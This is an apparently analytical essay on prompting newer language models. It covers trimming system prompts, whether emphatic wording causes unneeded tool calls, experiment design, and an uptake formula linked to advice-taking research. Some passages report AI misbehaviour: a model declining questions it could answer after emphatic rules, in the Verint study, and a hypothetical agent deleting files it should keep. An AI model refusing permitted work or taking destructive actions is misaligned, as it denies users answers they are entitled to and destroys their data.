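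For example, a skill for fixing bugs could tell the model to restate the problem, list three possible causes and test them in order. This would stop a weaker model from settling on its first guess. A stronger model might see the cause in the error message but still waste time inventing and testing two others because the skill requires three.

Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes its author's attempt to find such instructions. He asked Fable 5 to read the 166 instruction files his agents used and identify rules meant for weaker models. It flagged lines such as "restate the plan before acting". He says deleting them "made outputs better, not worse", though he gives no figures. He made the final decision on each deletion himself, which seems wise when a model is reviewing its own restrictions.

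Fable 5 still needs some restraints. Anthropic says the model sometimes writes comments that only narrate the next line of code, and that one short request for brevity works as well as a list of habits to avoid. But for unrequested tidying, Anthropic supplies a paragraph of prohibitions, including "Don't add features, refactor, or introduce abstractions" beyond what the task requires. Product Compass lists similar rules among those that Claude Code now keeps only for weaker models, so Anthropic seems to offer other developers an instruction for Fable 5 that it no longer gives the model in Claude Code. Anthropic presents the paragraph as a remedy for unrequested tidying at higher effort, so developers who don't see that problem have no reason to include it.

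### A longer prompt for weaker models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but users can capture the text that the program sends to the model. Product Compass counted the words in the captured text.

| Model | Words in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, before the cut | 2,686 |
| Opus 4.8, after the cut, with memory on | 830 |
| Opus 4.8, after the cut, with memory off | 514 |
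| Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 2,094 |

Claude's memory feature lets it keep notes between sessions. The cut for Opus 4.8 is 69 per cent with memory on and 81 per cent with it off, so only the second figure matches Anthropic's. Such differences are expected because, as *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) showed from leaked source code, the program always includes some parts of the prompt and adds others depending on the session, for example on which tools are available.

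The captures support Wu's statement that Claude Code has "a different system prompt per model now". She said that older models still get the full prompt, but the split doesn't quite follow age. Sonnet 5 gets the long version, including "don't write comments", while Opus 4.8 gets the short one despite its lower version number. Anthropic apparently divides the models by how much it trusts their judgement.

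Sharing a prompt across models caused a problem in April 2026. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic acknowledged that the line, combined with other prompt changes, had made coding worse. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also got worse, though the line was meant for Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it after four days and told its developers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

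Many developers can't do this so easily. Willison pointed out that relying on the model's judgement "does break down" for someone who sends simple tasks to cheaper models. Such a developer may need two versions of the prompt, as with the checking instructions for Opus 5. Willison asked whether Fable or Opus could write fuller instructions when delegating to Haiku, a smaller model, but Wu said the team had no hard data on that.

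Users' own files are harder to divide by model. A project's CLAUDE.md normally stays the same when somebody switches models, so Fable will also read a rule added for Haiku. Wu's test of whether an instruction is accurate in every case is useful here. For example, "Keep all type definitions in one file" describes how the project works, so it remains true whichever model reads it. Anthropic recommends using most of CLAUDE.md for this kind of information.

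### What an unchanged score can show

Anthropic reports only that it measured no loss in Claude's scores on its coding tests after removing the text. This shows that the text was unnecessary for those tests, but gives little evidence that it was harmful, since removing harmful text should have raised the scores. OpenAI reported higher scores from leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, but it tested a different model and made different cuts.

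"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the tests can detect, and Anthropic doesn't publish the scores or the number of tasks. On a test with 500 tasks, the number a model solves may vary by several between runs by chance. The length limit in the April incident had passed "multiple weeks of internal testing". Anthropic saw a 3 per cent drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on one test only when it removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests. Its testing could therefore also miss the effect of removing most of the prompt.

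Anthropic promised afterwards to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, so its tests in July were probably better. But when Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved results, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team mainly optimises for capability, such as whether Claude fully fixes a bug and passes the tests. The team is adding tests for annoying behaviour, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, but these don't yet cover everything.

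The comment rule is an example of something a capability test can miss. The computer ignores comments, so the newspaper's refund function passes the same tests with three paragraphs of explanation, one line or none. Anthropic's claim that newer models handle comments well must be based on something else, presumably people or models reading the code.

Breunig found a similar gap when he gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code a set of programming problems, once with its usual system prompt and once with the prompt from OpenAI's Codex. With the usual prompt, the model tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With the Codex prompt, it read the documentation first and then wrote the solution once. The model solved every problem in the sample with both prompts, so a score would not have shown this difference.

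Like Cursor, Anthropic also made many changes together, so the result can't separate the effect of less emphatic wording from the rest.

### Rules for highly important areas

The strong rules were originally written to prevent rare accidents, which are the hardest thing to test for. Suppose that removing a rule makes Claude delete a file it should have kept in one task out of 1,000. A test of 500 tasks has about a 61 per cent chance of including no such accident. If users run 100,000 tasks a day, they will lose about 100 files daily. Even if an accident happens during the test, it may not be counted, because a bug fix can pass after Claude has deleted an unrelated file.

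Claude Code also has a safeguard against this outside the system prompt. In its auto mode, which Anthropic released to the public in March 2026, a separate Claude model checks proposed actions against the user's instructions and can block them. Such a check may make it safer to shorten the prompt, although Wu said auto mode doesn't catch everything.

Anthropic's advice on skills makes an exception for such cases. It says to avoid overconstraining skills "except in highly important areas". The advice doesn't define these areas, but Anthropic's Fable 5 guide suggests some. One sample instruction tells the model to pause for the user before a destructive or irreversible action. Another tells it to check, before a restart, deletion or configuration change, that the evidence supports "that specific action", because a familiar symptom may have an unfamiliar cause. Both rules are firm, but they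 don't need capitals and wouldn't stop Claude from writing a docstring.

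## Measuring whether emphasis causes overtriggering

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that emphatic wording can make newer models do too much, but their published cases can't establish that the emphasis is responsible. When Cursor revised a block of its prompt for GPT-5, it softened the tone, narrowed the scope and renamed the block together, and GPT-5 was already more active by default than its predecessors. Similarly, if a developer moves from an older Claude model to Opus 4.6, keeps "CRITICAL: You MUST" and sees tool calls rise, the new model may be reacting more strongly to the emphasis, following every instruction more closely, or exploring more regardless of the prompt.

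Each of these calls for a different edit, so a developer needs an experiment that can separate them.

### An experiment with ten conditions

Suppose the newspaper wants to find out why its assistant searches the web too often. It could write the search instruction in four ways.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Search when the answer may have changed" | "Search before every answer" |
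| Emphatic | "CRITICAL: You MUST search when the answer may have changed" | "CRITICAL: You MUST search before every answer" |

The emphatic versions add the same three words to the plain ones, so the tone changes while the scope stays the same. The newspaper runs all four prompts on an older and a newer model, and also runs each model with no search instruction to measure its default, for a total of ten conditions. All ten use the same requests, tool description and effort setting. In each, the newspaper counts the searches that readers needed and those they didn't.

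| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The newer model reacts more strongly to emphasis | At the same scope, the three words add more unneeded searches on the newer model than on the older one |
| The scope is too broad | "Before every answer" produces the excess with or without the three words |
| The newer model's default is more active | The newer model searches too much with no instruction |
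| The newer model follows all instructions more closely | Unneeded searches rise under both broad wordings but stay rare under both narrow ones |

More than one of these can be true at once, and the ten conditions would show how much each contributes.

The narrow emphatic wording is the most informative one to test on the newer model. If the model searches before replying to "thank you" under this wording but not under the plain version, the emphasis has made it interpret the instruction too broadly, as Anthropic's warning about "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." implies. The broad wording is poorly suited to detecting this effect because the newer model may already search before nearly every answer when the wording is plain, so emphasis could barely increase the search rate.

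The experiment also needs to include the older model. Results from the newer model alone can show that emphasis adds unneeded searches there, but not that this effect has grown. To test the claim in the warnings that it has, the experiment must compare the increase in unneeded searches on the newer model with the increase on the older one.

"CRITICAL" also combines two kinds of emphasis, since the word means something is important and the capitals make it stand out. An eleventh condition with "critical: you must" in lower case would help to separate them. A tester could also vary the strength of the emphasis. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) did this with tips, promising GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 $1, $10, $100 or $1000, and also tested telling the models they would get no tip.

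No published study appears to have tested every combination of emphasis and scope on both an older and a newer model and counted unneeded tool calls. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

### Capitals by themselves

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only letter case. They tested 13 models, four of which also accept images. For the text tests, they found the words containing the answer in benchmark questions and put them in capitals, title case, lower case or alternating capitals. They measured accuracy and the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text contributes as the model processes the rest.

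On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised attention to the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered accuracy by up to 13.96 points. More attention to text therefore doesn't reliably lead to better use of it.

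These results make it plausible that capitals in a prompt have some effect. But capitalising the answer to a question gives the model a hint, which a developer who capitalises "MUST" isn't doing. None of these tests measured whether a model obeyed an instruction or called a tool.

The accuracy of the two text-only reasoning models typically changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that deliberation filters out typographic cues. Both models were small, but if the same holds for larger ones, capitals may matter little in the many current products that let a model reason before it answers. Deliberation wouldn't remove the meaning of the word "critical", though, and might even lead a model to give the word more weight.

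*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions from supplied documents. The team first ran the old prompt unchanged on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, then tried a version with the key instructions in capitals.

| Test set | Change in correct answers | 90% interval | "I don't know", original prompt | "I don't know", capitals |
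|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verint's own questions | +2.6 points | −2.0 to +7.6 | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| HotpotQA, a public test | +1.7 points | −1.1 to +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Casey and colleagues see some evidence of improvement here and think capitals might deserve further testing, but both intervals include zero. The model also answered "I don't know" more often, especially on Verint's own questions. The prompt includes rules to answer strictly from the sources and to flag questions the model can't answer. If the capitals were in those rules, they may have made the model decline questions it could have answered, which would be overcompliance. However, prompts written by an automatic optimiser had a similar effect, raising the share of "I don't know" answers to between 6.4 and 7.5 per cent on the two sets. Verint also prefers an honest refusal to a wrong answer, so it might welcome some of the increase.

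Research on threats and politeness is even less relevant to the question. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that threats were strongly associated with changes in three models' performance, but acknowledges that its design can't establish what caused them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness sometimes helped a model answer and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which. Both studies concern how well models answer, so a developer can't use either to predict how often a model will search.

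### Wording that changes tool calls

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. The researchers gave a model a request and two tools that were identical except for a sentence added to one description, then recorded which tool the model used correctly. They ran every pair in both orders because order also has a large effect. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent.

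| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1, edited : original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited : original |
|---|---|---|
| The function "should be called whenever possible" | 3.0 : 1 | 2.0 : 1 |
| It is "the most effective function for this purpose" | 4.4 : 1 | 3.2 : 1 |
| Both claims together | 7.5 : 1 | 7.8 : 1 |

None of these sentences uses capitals. "Whenever possible" is a scope phrase, and "most effective" is a claim about quality, which was false because the tools were the same. By contrast, rewriting the description in a more professional tone made little difference. Across ten models, the professional version got 46.6 per cent of uses and the original got 44.0 per cent. Content seems to have mattered much more than tone, although Faghih and colleagues tested professional and casual tones but not a shouting one.

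Every request in this study needed a tool, so the study could measure whether the edited sentence drew calls away from the competing tool, but not whether it triggered unneeded calls on requests such as thank-you notes. A sentence that gets a tool chosen over an identical one seven times out of eight might add very few calls when the only alternative is to answer directly.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, come closer, because they counted both unneeded and missed tool calls. The paper is mainly about detecting and correcting these errors inside the model, but it also compares three system prompts on Qwen3-4B, with and without thinking: a terse "guarded" prompt, a "neutral" one, and an emphatic "directive" one with a "MUST NOT call" clause.

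| Prompt | Unneeded calls, no thinking | Missed calls, no thinking | Unneeded calls, thinking | Missed calls, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 15.7% |
| Neutral | 29.7% | 17.3% | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| Directive | 26.0% | 13.8% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

The emphasis here discourages tool calls, the opposite of the newspaper's problem. It had some of the intended effect, since the directive prompt produced the fewest unneeded calls. Ke and colleagues believe the clause also discouraged calls on requests that needed a tool. The comparison with the guarded prompt fits this, but with thinking off, the directive prompt missed fewer calls than the neutral one. The three prompts also differ in more than their emphasis, so we can't tell from the table what the emphasis contributed.

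Turning on thinking had a much larger effect on unneeded calls than any change of wording. It cut them from about 30 per cent to 2 per cent or less, but missed calls rose under every prompt. A developer who changes the wording and the effort setting together could easily credit the wording with an improvement that came from the setting.

An unneeded call in this study also differs from a needless search. The model had either no tool or one that didn't fit the request, so any call was a mistake. The newspaper's search tool can find the year of a battle when a reader asks for it, but the search is unnecessary. Avoiding unnecessary searches may be harder or easier for a model than avoiding calls to missing or unsuitable tools.

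The study's main experiment is a useful comparison for emphasis and conditions. Ke and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to call tools, either on every request or only on those where a detector predicted a mistake.

| Change to Qwen3-4B | Unneeded calls | Needed calls made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Discourage calls on every request | 0.6% | 51.1% |
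| Encourage calls on every request | 57.6% | 91.1% |
| Correct only where the detector predicts a mistake | 3.4% | 91.1% |

The uniform push reduced one kind of error and increased the other, while the selective correction reduced both. Emphasis may act like the uniform push, lowering the model's threshold for calling a tool without making it better at distinguishing useful calls from unnecessary ones. A good condition would act more like the selective correction. This is only an analogy, because these changes bypassed the prompt, but it suggests what to look for in the ten-condition experiment. If "CRITICAL: You MUST" raises both needed and unneeded searches, it has lowered the threshold for searching. If a reworded condition raises needed searches and lowers unneeded ones, the model has become better at distinguishing the two.

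### Test sets that include requests without a tool

A tester can take some of the requests for this experiment from *When2Call*, a benchmark that Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built to test how well models decide when to call a tool. They noted that earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether a model called the right tool with the right inputs. Models that were then among the best at tool calling still had significant room for improvement on *When2Call*. According to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the test set has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and 300 that a model grades. Each has a label for the correct action, which may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline because no tool fits.

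A tester can use those labels to distinguish several failures that a simple count of calls would combine. If NewTelco's assistant invents a phone number, it has called a tool when it should have asked a question. If the newspaper's assistant searches before saying "you're welcome", it has called a tool when it should have answered directly. Running When2Call under plain and emphatic system prompts would be a fairly easy first test of the warnings. The multiple-choice part is limited because picking the best of several prepared responses isn't the same as deciding unprompted to search.

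*SMART* (2025) uses training to reduce unneeded tool calls. Its dataset has more than 3,000 questions in three domains, and splits the reasoning for each into steps a model can do from its own knowledge and steps that require a tool. This is meant to teach the model where its knowledge runs out. If companies train on data like this, newer models will make fewer unneeded calls whatever the prompt contains. This is another reason why comparing two models can't isolate the effect of wording.

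### Two hundred requests

A developer can choose a prompt for one product without settling the general question. Suppose the newspaper tests the two narrow wordings from the experiment on 200 requests, of which 50 need a search and 150 don't.

| Model and wording | Needed searches made, of 50 | Unneeded searches, of 150 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, emphatic | 45 | 12 | 90% | 79% |
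| Newer model, emphatic | 50 | 75 | 100% | 40% |
| Newer model, plain | 47 | 6 | 94% | 89% |

Recall is the share of needed searches that the model made, and precision is the share of its searches that were needed. With the emphatic wording, the newer model's recall is 50/50, or 100 per cent, and its precision is 50/(50 + 75), or 40 per cent. With the plain wording, its recall is 47/50, or 94 per cent, and its precision is 47/(47 + 6), or about 89 per cent.

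Suppose the test set contained only the 50 requests that need a search. The three scores would be 45, 50 and 47, and the newspaper would keep the emphatic wording because of its perfect score. Precision would be 100 per cent in every row, because every request needs a search. An API setting that forces the model to search every time would also score 50 out of 50, although its precision on the full set would be only 25 per cent.

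Developers can easily build such one-sided tests by accident. A careful developer who saves each reported failure as a test may have a set after a year that consists almost entirely of questions on which the assistant failed to search.

On the full set, the plain wording misses three needed searches and avoids 69 unneeded ones. Whether 69 faster replies justify three stale answers depends on the subject, and a newspaper might decide differently from a pharmacy. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference of 69, but it could explain the difference of three. If both wordings were equally likely to miss a needed search, all three misses would fall on the same wording a quarter of the time.

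Precision also depends on how many requests need a search. In the newspaper's real traffic, 40 of every 100 messages need one, compared with 25 in the test set. If the newer model behaves the same way on both, the emphatic wording leads to 40 needed and 30 unneeded searches per 100 real messages. Precision then rises from 40 per cent on the test set to 57 per cent on real traffic, without any change in the model. It is therefore safer to compare prompts by the share of needed searches made and the share of other requests that trigger a search.

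The table is enough to choose a wording for the newer model, but it can't show whether that model is more sensitive to emphasis, because nobody has run the plain wording on the older one. Suppose that run gives 25 needed searches and 4 unneeded ones. The emphasis would then have added 20 needed and 8 unneeded searches on the older model, compared with 3 needed and 69 unneeded ones on the newer model. Given those results, the developer was right to add the emphasis for the older model and would be right to remove it for the newer one.

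### Testing a prompt on a new model

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, whose product turns questions into database queries, moved its prompts between OpenAI models. The old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 often left out things that the question only implied, such as sorting by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added incorrect sorting. After Tursio rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and worked examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

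Some of the initial drop was predictable, because when a company edits a prompt until it passes every test on one model, the score on any other model can only be equal or lower. Running the new prompts on the old model would show whether they were better in general or only suited GPT-4.1.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend running a set of tests on the new model, revising the prompts behind the failures with the help of the model's prompting guide, and repeating this until everything passes. They then run the tests for the existing product, and extend the first set if something breaks. This works well for faults that make an answer wrong. An unneeded search usually leaves the answer right, so a test that checks only the answer will pass. For overtriggering, the procedure needs a few changes:

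1. Collect real requests that need the tool, requests that don't, and some doubtful ones. Label them before looking at any model's output.
2. Run the old prompt on both models, and run the new model without the instruction.
3. Remove one element at a time from the old prompt, such as the emphatic words, the scope word or a repeated copy of the rule. Count needed and unneeded calls after each change.
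4. Run every version several times.
5. Check the chosen version on requests that played no part in choosing it.
6. Repeat the tests for each model and effort setting that the product uses.

The labels in the first step take more judgement than they seem to. When three people at Verint graded the same answers, they sometimes disagreed, and in one example a grader misread the source text. The newspaper's editors would probably disagree about "Is the bridge still closed?" too. If most of a prompt's apparent advantage comes from disputed cases like this, the editors need to agree on a rule for labelling them before changing the prompt. Developers who use a model to label answers should compare a sample with human labels. On Verint's own questions, even the best automatic judge accepted about 38 per cent of the answers that people had marked wrong.

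Removing one element at a time can mislead when two elements have the same effect. If the instruction to search appears in both the system prompt and the tool description, deleting either copy may change nothing, and the developer may conclude that neither matters. A final run with both copies removed would reveal the error.

Repeated runs matter because a model's decision on the same request can vary. Ke and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B eight times on each of 829 requests for which no suitable tool existed, and got mixed decisions on 103. At that rate, about 25 requests in a set of 200 would get mixed decisions. The larger Qwen3-14B gave mixed decisions on only 36 of the 829. More runs make the result for each request more reliable but don't add variety, so testing 20 requests ten times each is a poor substitute for testing 200 different ones.

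The results of Ke and colleagues suggest that developers should not skip the last step when they move to a larger or newer model from the same company. With the same neutral prompt and no tool available, Qwen3-4B still tried to call a tool in 53 per cent of cases, Qwen3-8B in 9 per cent and Qwen3-14B in 42 per cent. A developer could not have predicted the 8B model's rate from the other two.

Shortened prompts don't always transfer between models either. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as each of several models allowed, then ran each shortened prompt ten times on every other model. Prompts shortened on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 worked well on five other models, averaging 96.7 per cent. Those shortened on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B transferred less well, and those from Qwen2.5-32B transferred worst. A prompt that a developer has trimmed until it barely works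 on one model may lack something that another model needs.

### "Pushy" descriptions of skills

Anthropic also gives the opposite advice. Its skill-creator skill helps people write other skills. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* explains that the start of every skill, including its description, is always in Claude's system prompt, even before Claude opens the skill. The description therefore works much like the newspaper's search instruction.

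The skill-creator instructions, which the third-party page *best practices* quotes, warn that Claude currently tends to "undertrigger" skills and ask for descriptions that are "a little bit 'pushy'". Their example starts with the description "How to build a simple fast dashboard to display internal data" and adds an instruction to use the skill "whenever the user mentions dashboards" or related topics such as internal metrics, and for any request to show the company's data.

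The added sentence pushes Claude without using capitals, by widening the scope and naming situations that Claude might otherwise miss. According to the developer's notes at juri.dev, skill-creator also recommends explaining why something matters instead of using heavy "MUST" and "NEVER" directives. The two recommendations are compatible because a description can cover more cases without more emphatic wording.

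However, a wider scope can also cause overtriggering. "Whenever the user mentions dashboards" includes someone who wants to correct a spelling mistake in an email about dashboards. A model that takes the description literally would open the skill, read instructions it doesn't need, and perhaps offer to build something. A test with only requests for dashboards would make the pushy description look better, for the same reason that the 50 requests made the emphatic prompt look better.

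mcp-methods' *Writing Effective Skills* recommends combining some pushiness with a statement of what the skill is not for. It cites Anthropic's skill for Word documents, which says "Do NOT use for PDFs, spreadsheets, Google Docs". Here the capitals accompany a limit on the scope, and the limit would be just as clear without them. mcp-methods also expanded one of its own descriptions, for a tool that searches code, from about 15 words to about 130, with separate lists of when to use it and when to skip it. If Claude then uses the tool more appropriately, either list could be responsible, and someone would have to remove them one at a time to find out.

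## Choosing an instruction by how far it will be followed

A developer who asks a model for more than they want relies on a prediction of how far the model will fall short. People do this to each other too. An editor who needs an article by Friday asks for it by Wednesday, and is embarrassed when a new reporter cancels a weekend trip to meet the Wednesday deadline. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have each studied part of this problem, mostly without considering language models.

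### Two searches by default, six wanted

A simple model helps to separate the causes. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It rearranges the definition of uptake so that it predicts behaviour:

behaviour = (1 − u) × default + u × request

Here u is the uptake, which is 0 if the model ignores the instruction and 1 if it follows the instruction exactly.

Suppose the newspaper's reporters have a research assistant that makes 2 searches per question by default, and the editor wants 6. With an uptake of 0.5, a request for 6 produces only 4. To find the request that produces 6, the developer solves the formula for it:

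request = default + (target − default) / u = 2 + 4 / 0.5 = 10

The developer therefore asks for 10 searches and gets 6. Then the newspaper switches to a model with an uptake of 0.9. The same request now produces 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 searches, while a request for 6 would produce 5.6.

| Default | Uptake | Searches if asked for 6 | Searches if asked for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
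| 2 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

In the last two rows, the default also rises to 4, since newer models have often differed in their defaults as well. With the old request for 10, the higher default alone adds 1 search and the higher uptake alone adds 3.2. Together they add only 3.4, because the default has little effect on a model that follows the request closely. At an uptake of 0.9, raising the default by 2 searches adds only 0.2.

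That is true only when the instruction specifies an amount. Suppose the developer had written "search much more than you normally would", and the model took this to mean 8 more searches than its default. The behaviour is default + u × 8. The older model still makes 6 searches, but a newer one with a default of 4 and an uptake of 0.9 makes 11.2. The whole increase in the default shows up in the result, which is a reason to avoid asking for more without giving an amount.

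The formula also shows why exaggeration is risky even when it works. Each rise of 0.1 in uptake adds 0.8 searches when the prompt asks for 10, but 0.4 when it asks for 6. A model asked for 6 searches can't make more than 6, as long as its default is below 6 and the uptake is no higher than 1.

### When the uptake is uncertain

Developers rarely know a new model's uptake in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and the default is again 2 searches. To choose a request, the developer needs a measure of how bad a miss is. Squared error, a common choice, treats too many and too few searches alike and counts a miss of 4 as four times as bad as a miss of 2.

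Let x be the number of searches requested above the default. The model makes ux searches above the default, and the developer wants 4. The expected loss is

½(0.5x − 4)² + ½(0.9x − 4)²

This is smallest where its derivative is zero:

0.5(0.5x − 4) + 0.9(0.9x − 4) = 0

1.06x = 5.6, so x ≈ 5.3

The best request is therefore about 7.3 searches.

| Request | Searches at an uptake of 0.5 | Searches at an uptake of 0.9 | Expected loss |
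|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 7.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |

The request for 10 has by far the largest expected loss because, although it is exactly right half the time, it misses by 3.2 the other half. The plain request always falls short, but never by more than 2.

One might expect the best request to be the one that suits the average uptake of 0.7. That would be 2 + 4 / 0.7, or about 7.7, which has a slightly larger expected loss of 1.3. In general, the best x is

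(target − default) × (mean of u) / (mean of u²)

The mean of u² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so for a given average uptake u, the best request gets smaller as uncertainty grows. This is because a larger request multiplies any error in the developer's guess about uptake. Uncertainty about how closely a model will follow an instruction is therefore a reason to exaggerate less, even if the model is as likely to follow it less closely than expected as more closely.

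The best request changes when too many searches and too few are not equally bad. At a newspaper, a missing search may let an error into print, while an extra one costs a little money and takes a few seconds. If a shortfall is four times as bad as an excess of the same size, the best request rises to about 8.4, which gives 5.2 searches at an uptake of 0.5 or 7.8 at 0.9. If an excess is four times as bad, the best request falls to about 6.7, which gives 4.3 or 6.2. However unequal the two harms are, the best request stays between 6.4, which is exactly right for an uptake of 0.9, and 10, which is exactly right for 0.5.

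Squared error may also be the wrong measure. If the newspaper pays a fixed fee per search, the tenth unneeded search costs the same as the first. Suppose every missing search does one fixed amount of harm and every surplus search does another. Between 6.4 and 10, raising the request by one removes half a missing search if the uptake is 0.5, and adds 0.9 of a surplus search if the uptake is 0.9. The developer should ask for 10 if a missing search is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a surplus one, and for 6.4 if it is less. Under these assumptions, a compromise is never better than writing for one of the two cases.

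### How far people follow advice

Psychologists have measured something very like uptake in people for decades. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students guess the dates of 15 historical events. Each student then saw another student's guess for every question and could revise their own. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student had guessed 1905 and the adviser 1830. Yaniv defines the weight of advice as

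(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

This is the formula for uptake, with the initial estimate as the default and the advice as the request. The students' mean weight was 0.27, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy. A student with that weight would have moved from 1905 to about 1885. Moving halfway to the advice would have been almost exactly right, since the canal opened in 1869.

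Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good.

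A developer can't use these percentages to predict a model's uptake, because the students were free to ignore a stranger's guess, whereas a model is trained to follow the developer's instructions in a system prompt. Low uptake isn't necessarily a fault. According to the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but they also live in a world where trusting too much can be very harmful.

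The experiments are more useful for explaining why uptake varies. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this explanation and another, that people stay too close to the first number they thought of. If missing reasons are part of the problem, an adviser can explain the advice instead of exaggerating it. In the formula, this raises u without changing the request. If an explanation raised the research assistant's uptake from 0.5 to 0.8, a request for 6 would produce 5.2 searches instead of 4, with no risk of 9 after the next change of model. The experiments on people can't show whether explanations have this effect on language models.

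Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. He compares this with a 1966 experiment by Bochner and Insko, who gave people messages recommending different amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. The more extreme the recommendation, the less it changed people's views, as they began to think of counterarguments or doubt the source.

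This is a problem for anyone who exaggerates, because the calculation that led to a request for 10 searches assumed constant uptake. Suppose the older model's uptake is 0.5 for a request of 10 but only 0.25 for a request of 18. Both requests then produce 6 searches. Raising the request to 18 in the hope of getting 10 searches therefore adds none on the older model, and it leads to a larger excess on a more compliant one.

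Exaggeration can also make an adviser less credible. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the developer's earlier prompts, so a developer who exaggerates may lose less credibility. The loss could still occur within one long prompt if it labels several rules "critical" when they plainly aren't.

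*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from two psychologists, Soll and Larrick, that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies. An uptake of 0.5 could mean that the research assistant goes halfway on every question, or that it follows the request for 10 searches on half the questions and ignores it on the rest. In the second case it makes either 10 searches or 2. The average is the 6 that the editor wanted, but every question misses that number by 4, and the monthly bill for searches would not show the misses.

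### Exaggeration in communication games

Some writers care only about the average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a game in which one side knows something and the other acts on what the first side says. The main example is a financial analyst who wants investors to overvalue a stock.

In the standard version of this game, by Crawford and Sobel, the analyst can say anything without penalty and investors are fully rational. They know the analyst is biased and allow for it, so exaggeration doesn't mislead them on average, although some information is lost. Kartik and colleagues add investors who believe whatever the analyst tells them.

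Suppose the stock's true value is v, and the analyst wants the market's average response to be v + b, where b is the bias. A share c of investors are credulous and act on the message m as if it were true. The others work out the true value and act on that. The average response is cm + (1 − c)v. Setting this equal to v + b gives

m = v + b / c

This is the developer's formula, with the true value in place of the default and the credulous share in place of the uptake. If the stock is worth 2 and half the investors are credulous, an analyst who wants an average response of 6 announces 10.

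If nine tenths of the investors were credulous and the analyst still announced 10, the average response would be 9.2, the same excess as in the newspaper's case. This doesn't happen in the game, because the analyst knows what share of investors are credulous and would announce 6.4 instead. A developer who reuses an old prompt with a new model is like an analyst who doesn't know that this share has changed.

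The analyst gets the desired average whatever the share of credulous investors, but this harms those investors, who act on 10 when the stock is worth 2. If only a tenth of investors were credulous, the analyst would have to announce 42 to move the average by the same amount, which would badly deceive that tenth. Exaggeration therefore harms a literal reader most when the writer is used to being mostly ignored.

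The analyst can't rely on averages when there is only one investor, who may or may not be credulous. Kartik and colleagues show that a credulous investor goes further than the analyst wanted, and a sophisticated one doesn't go far enough. The developer who was uncertain about uptake saw the same pattern, with too many searches in one case (6.8) and too few in the other (4.6).

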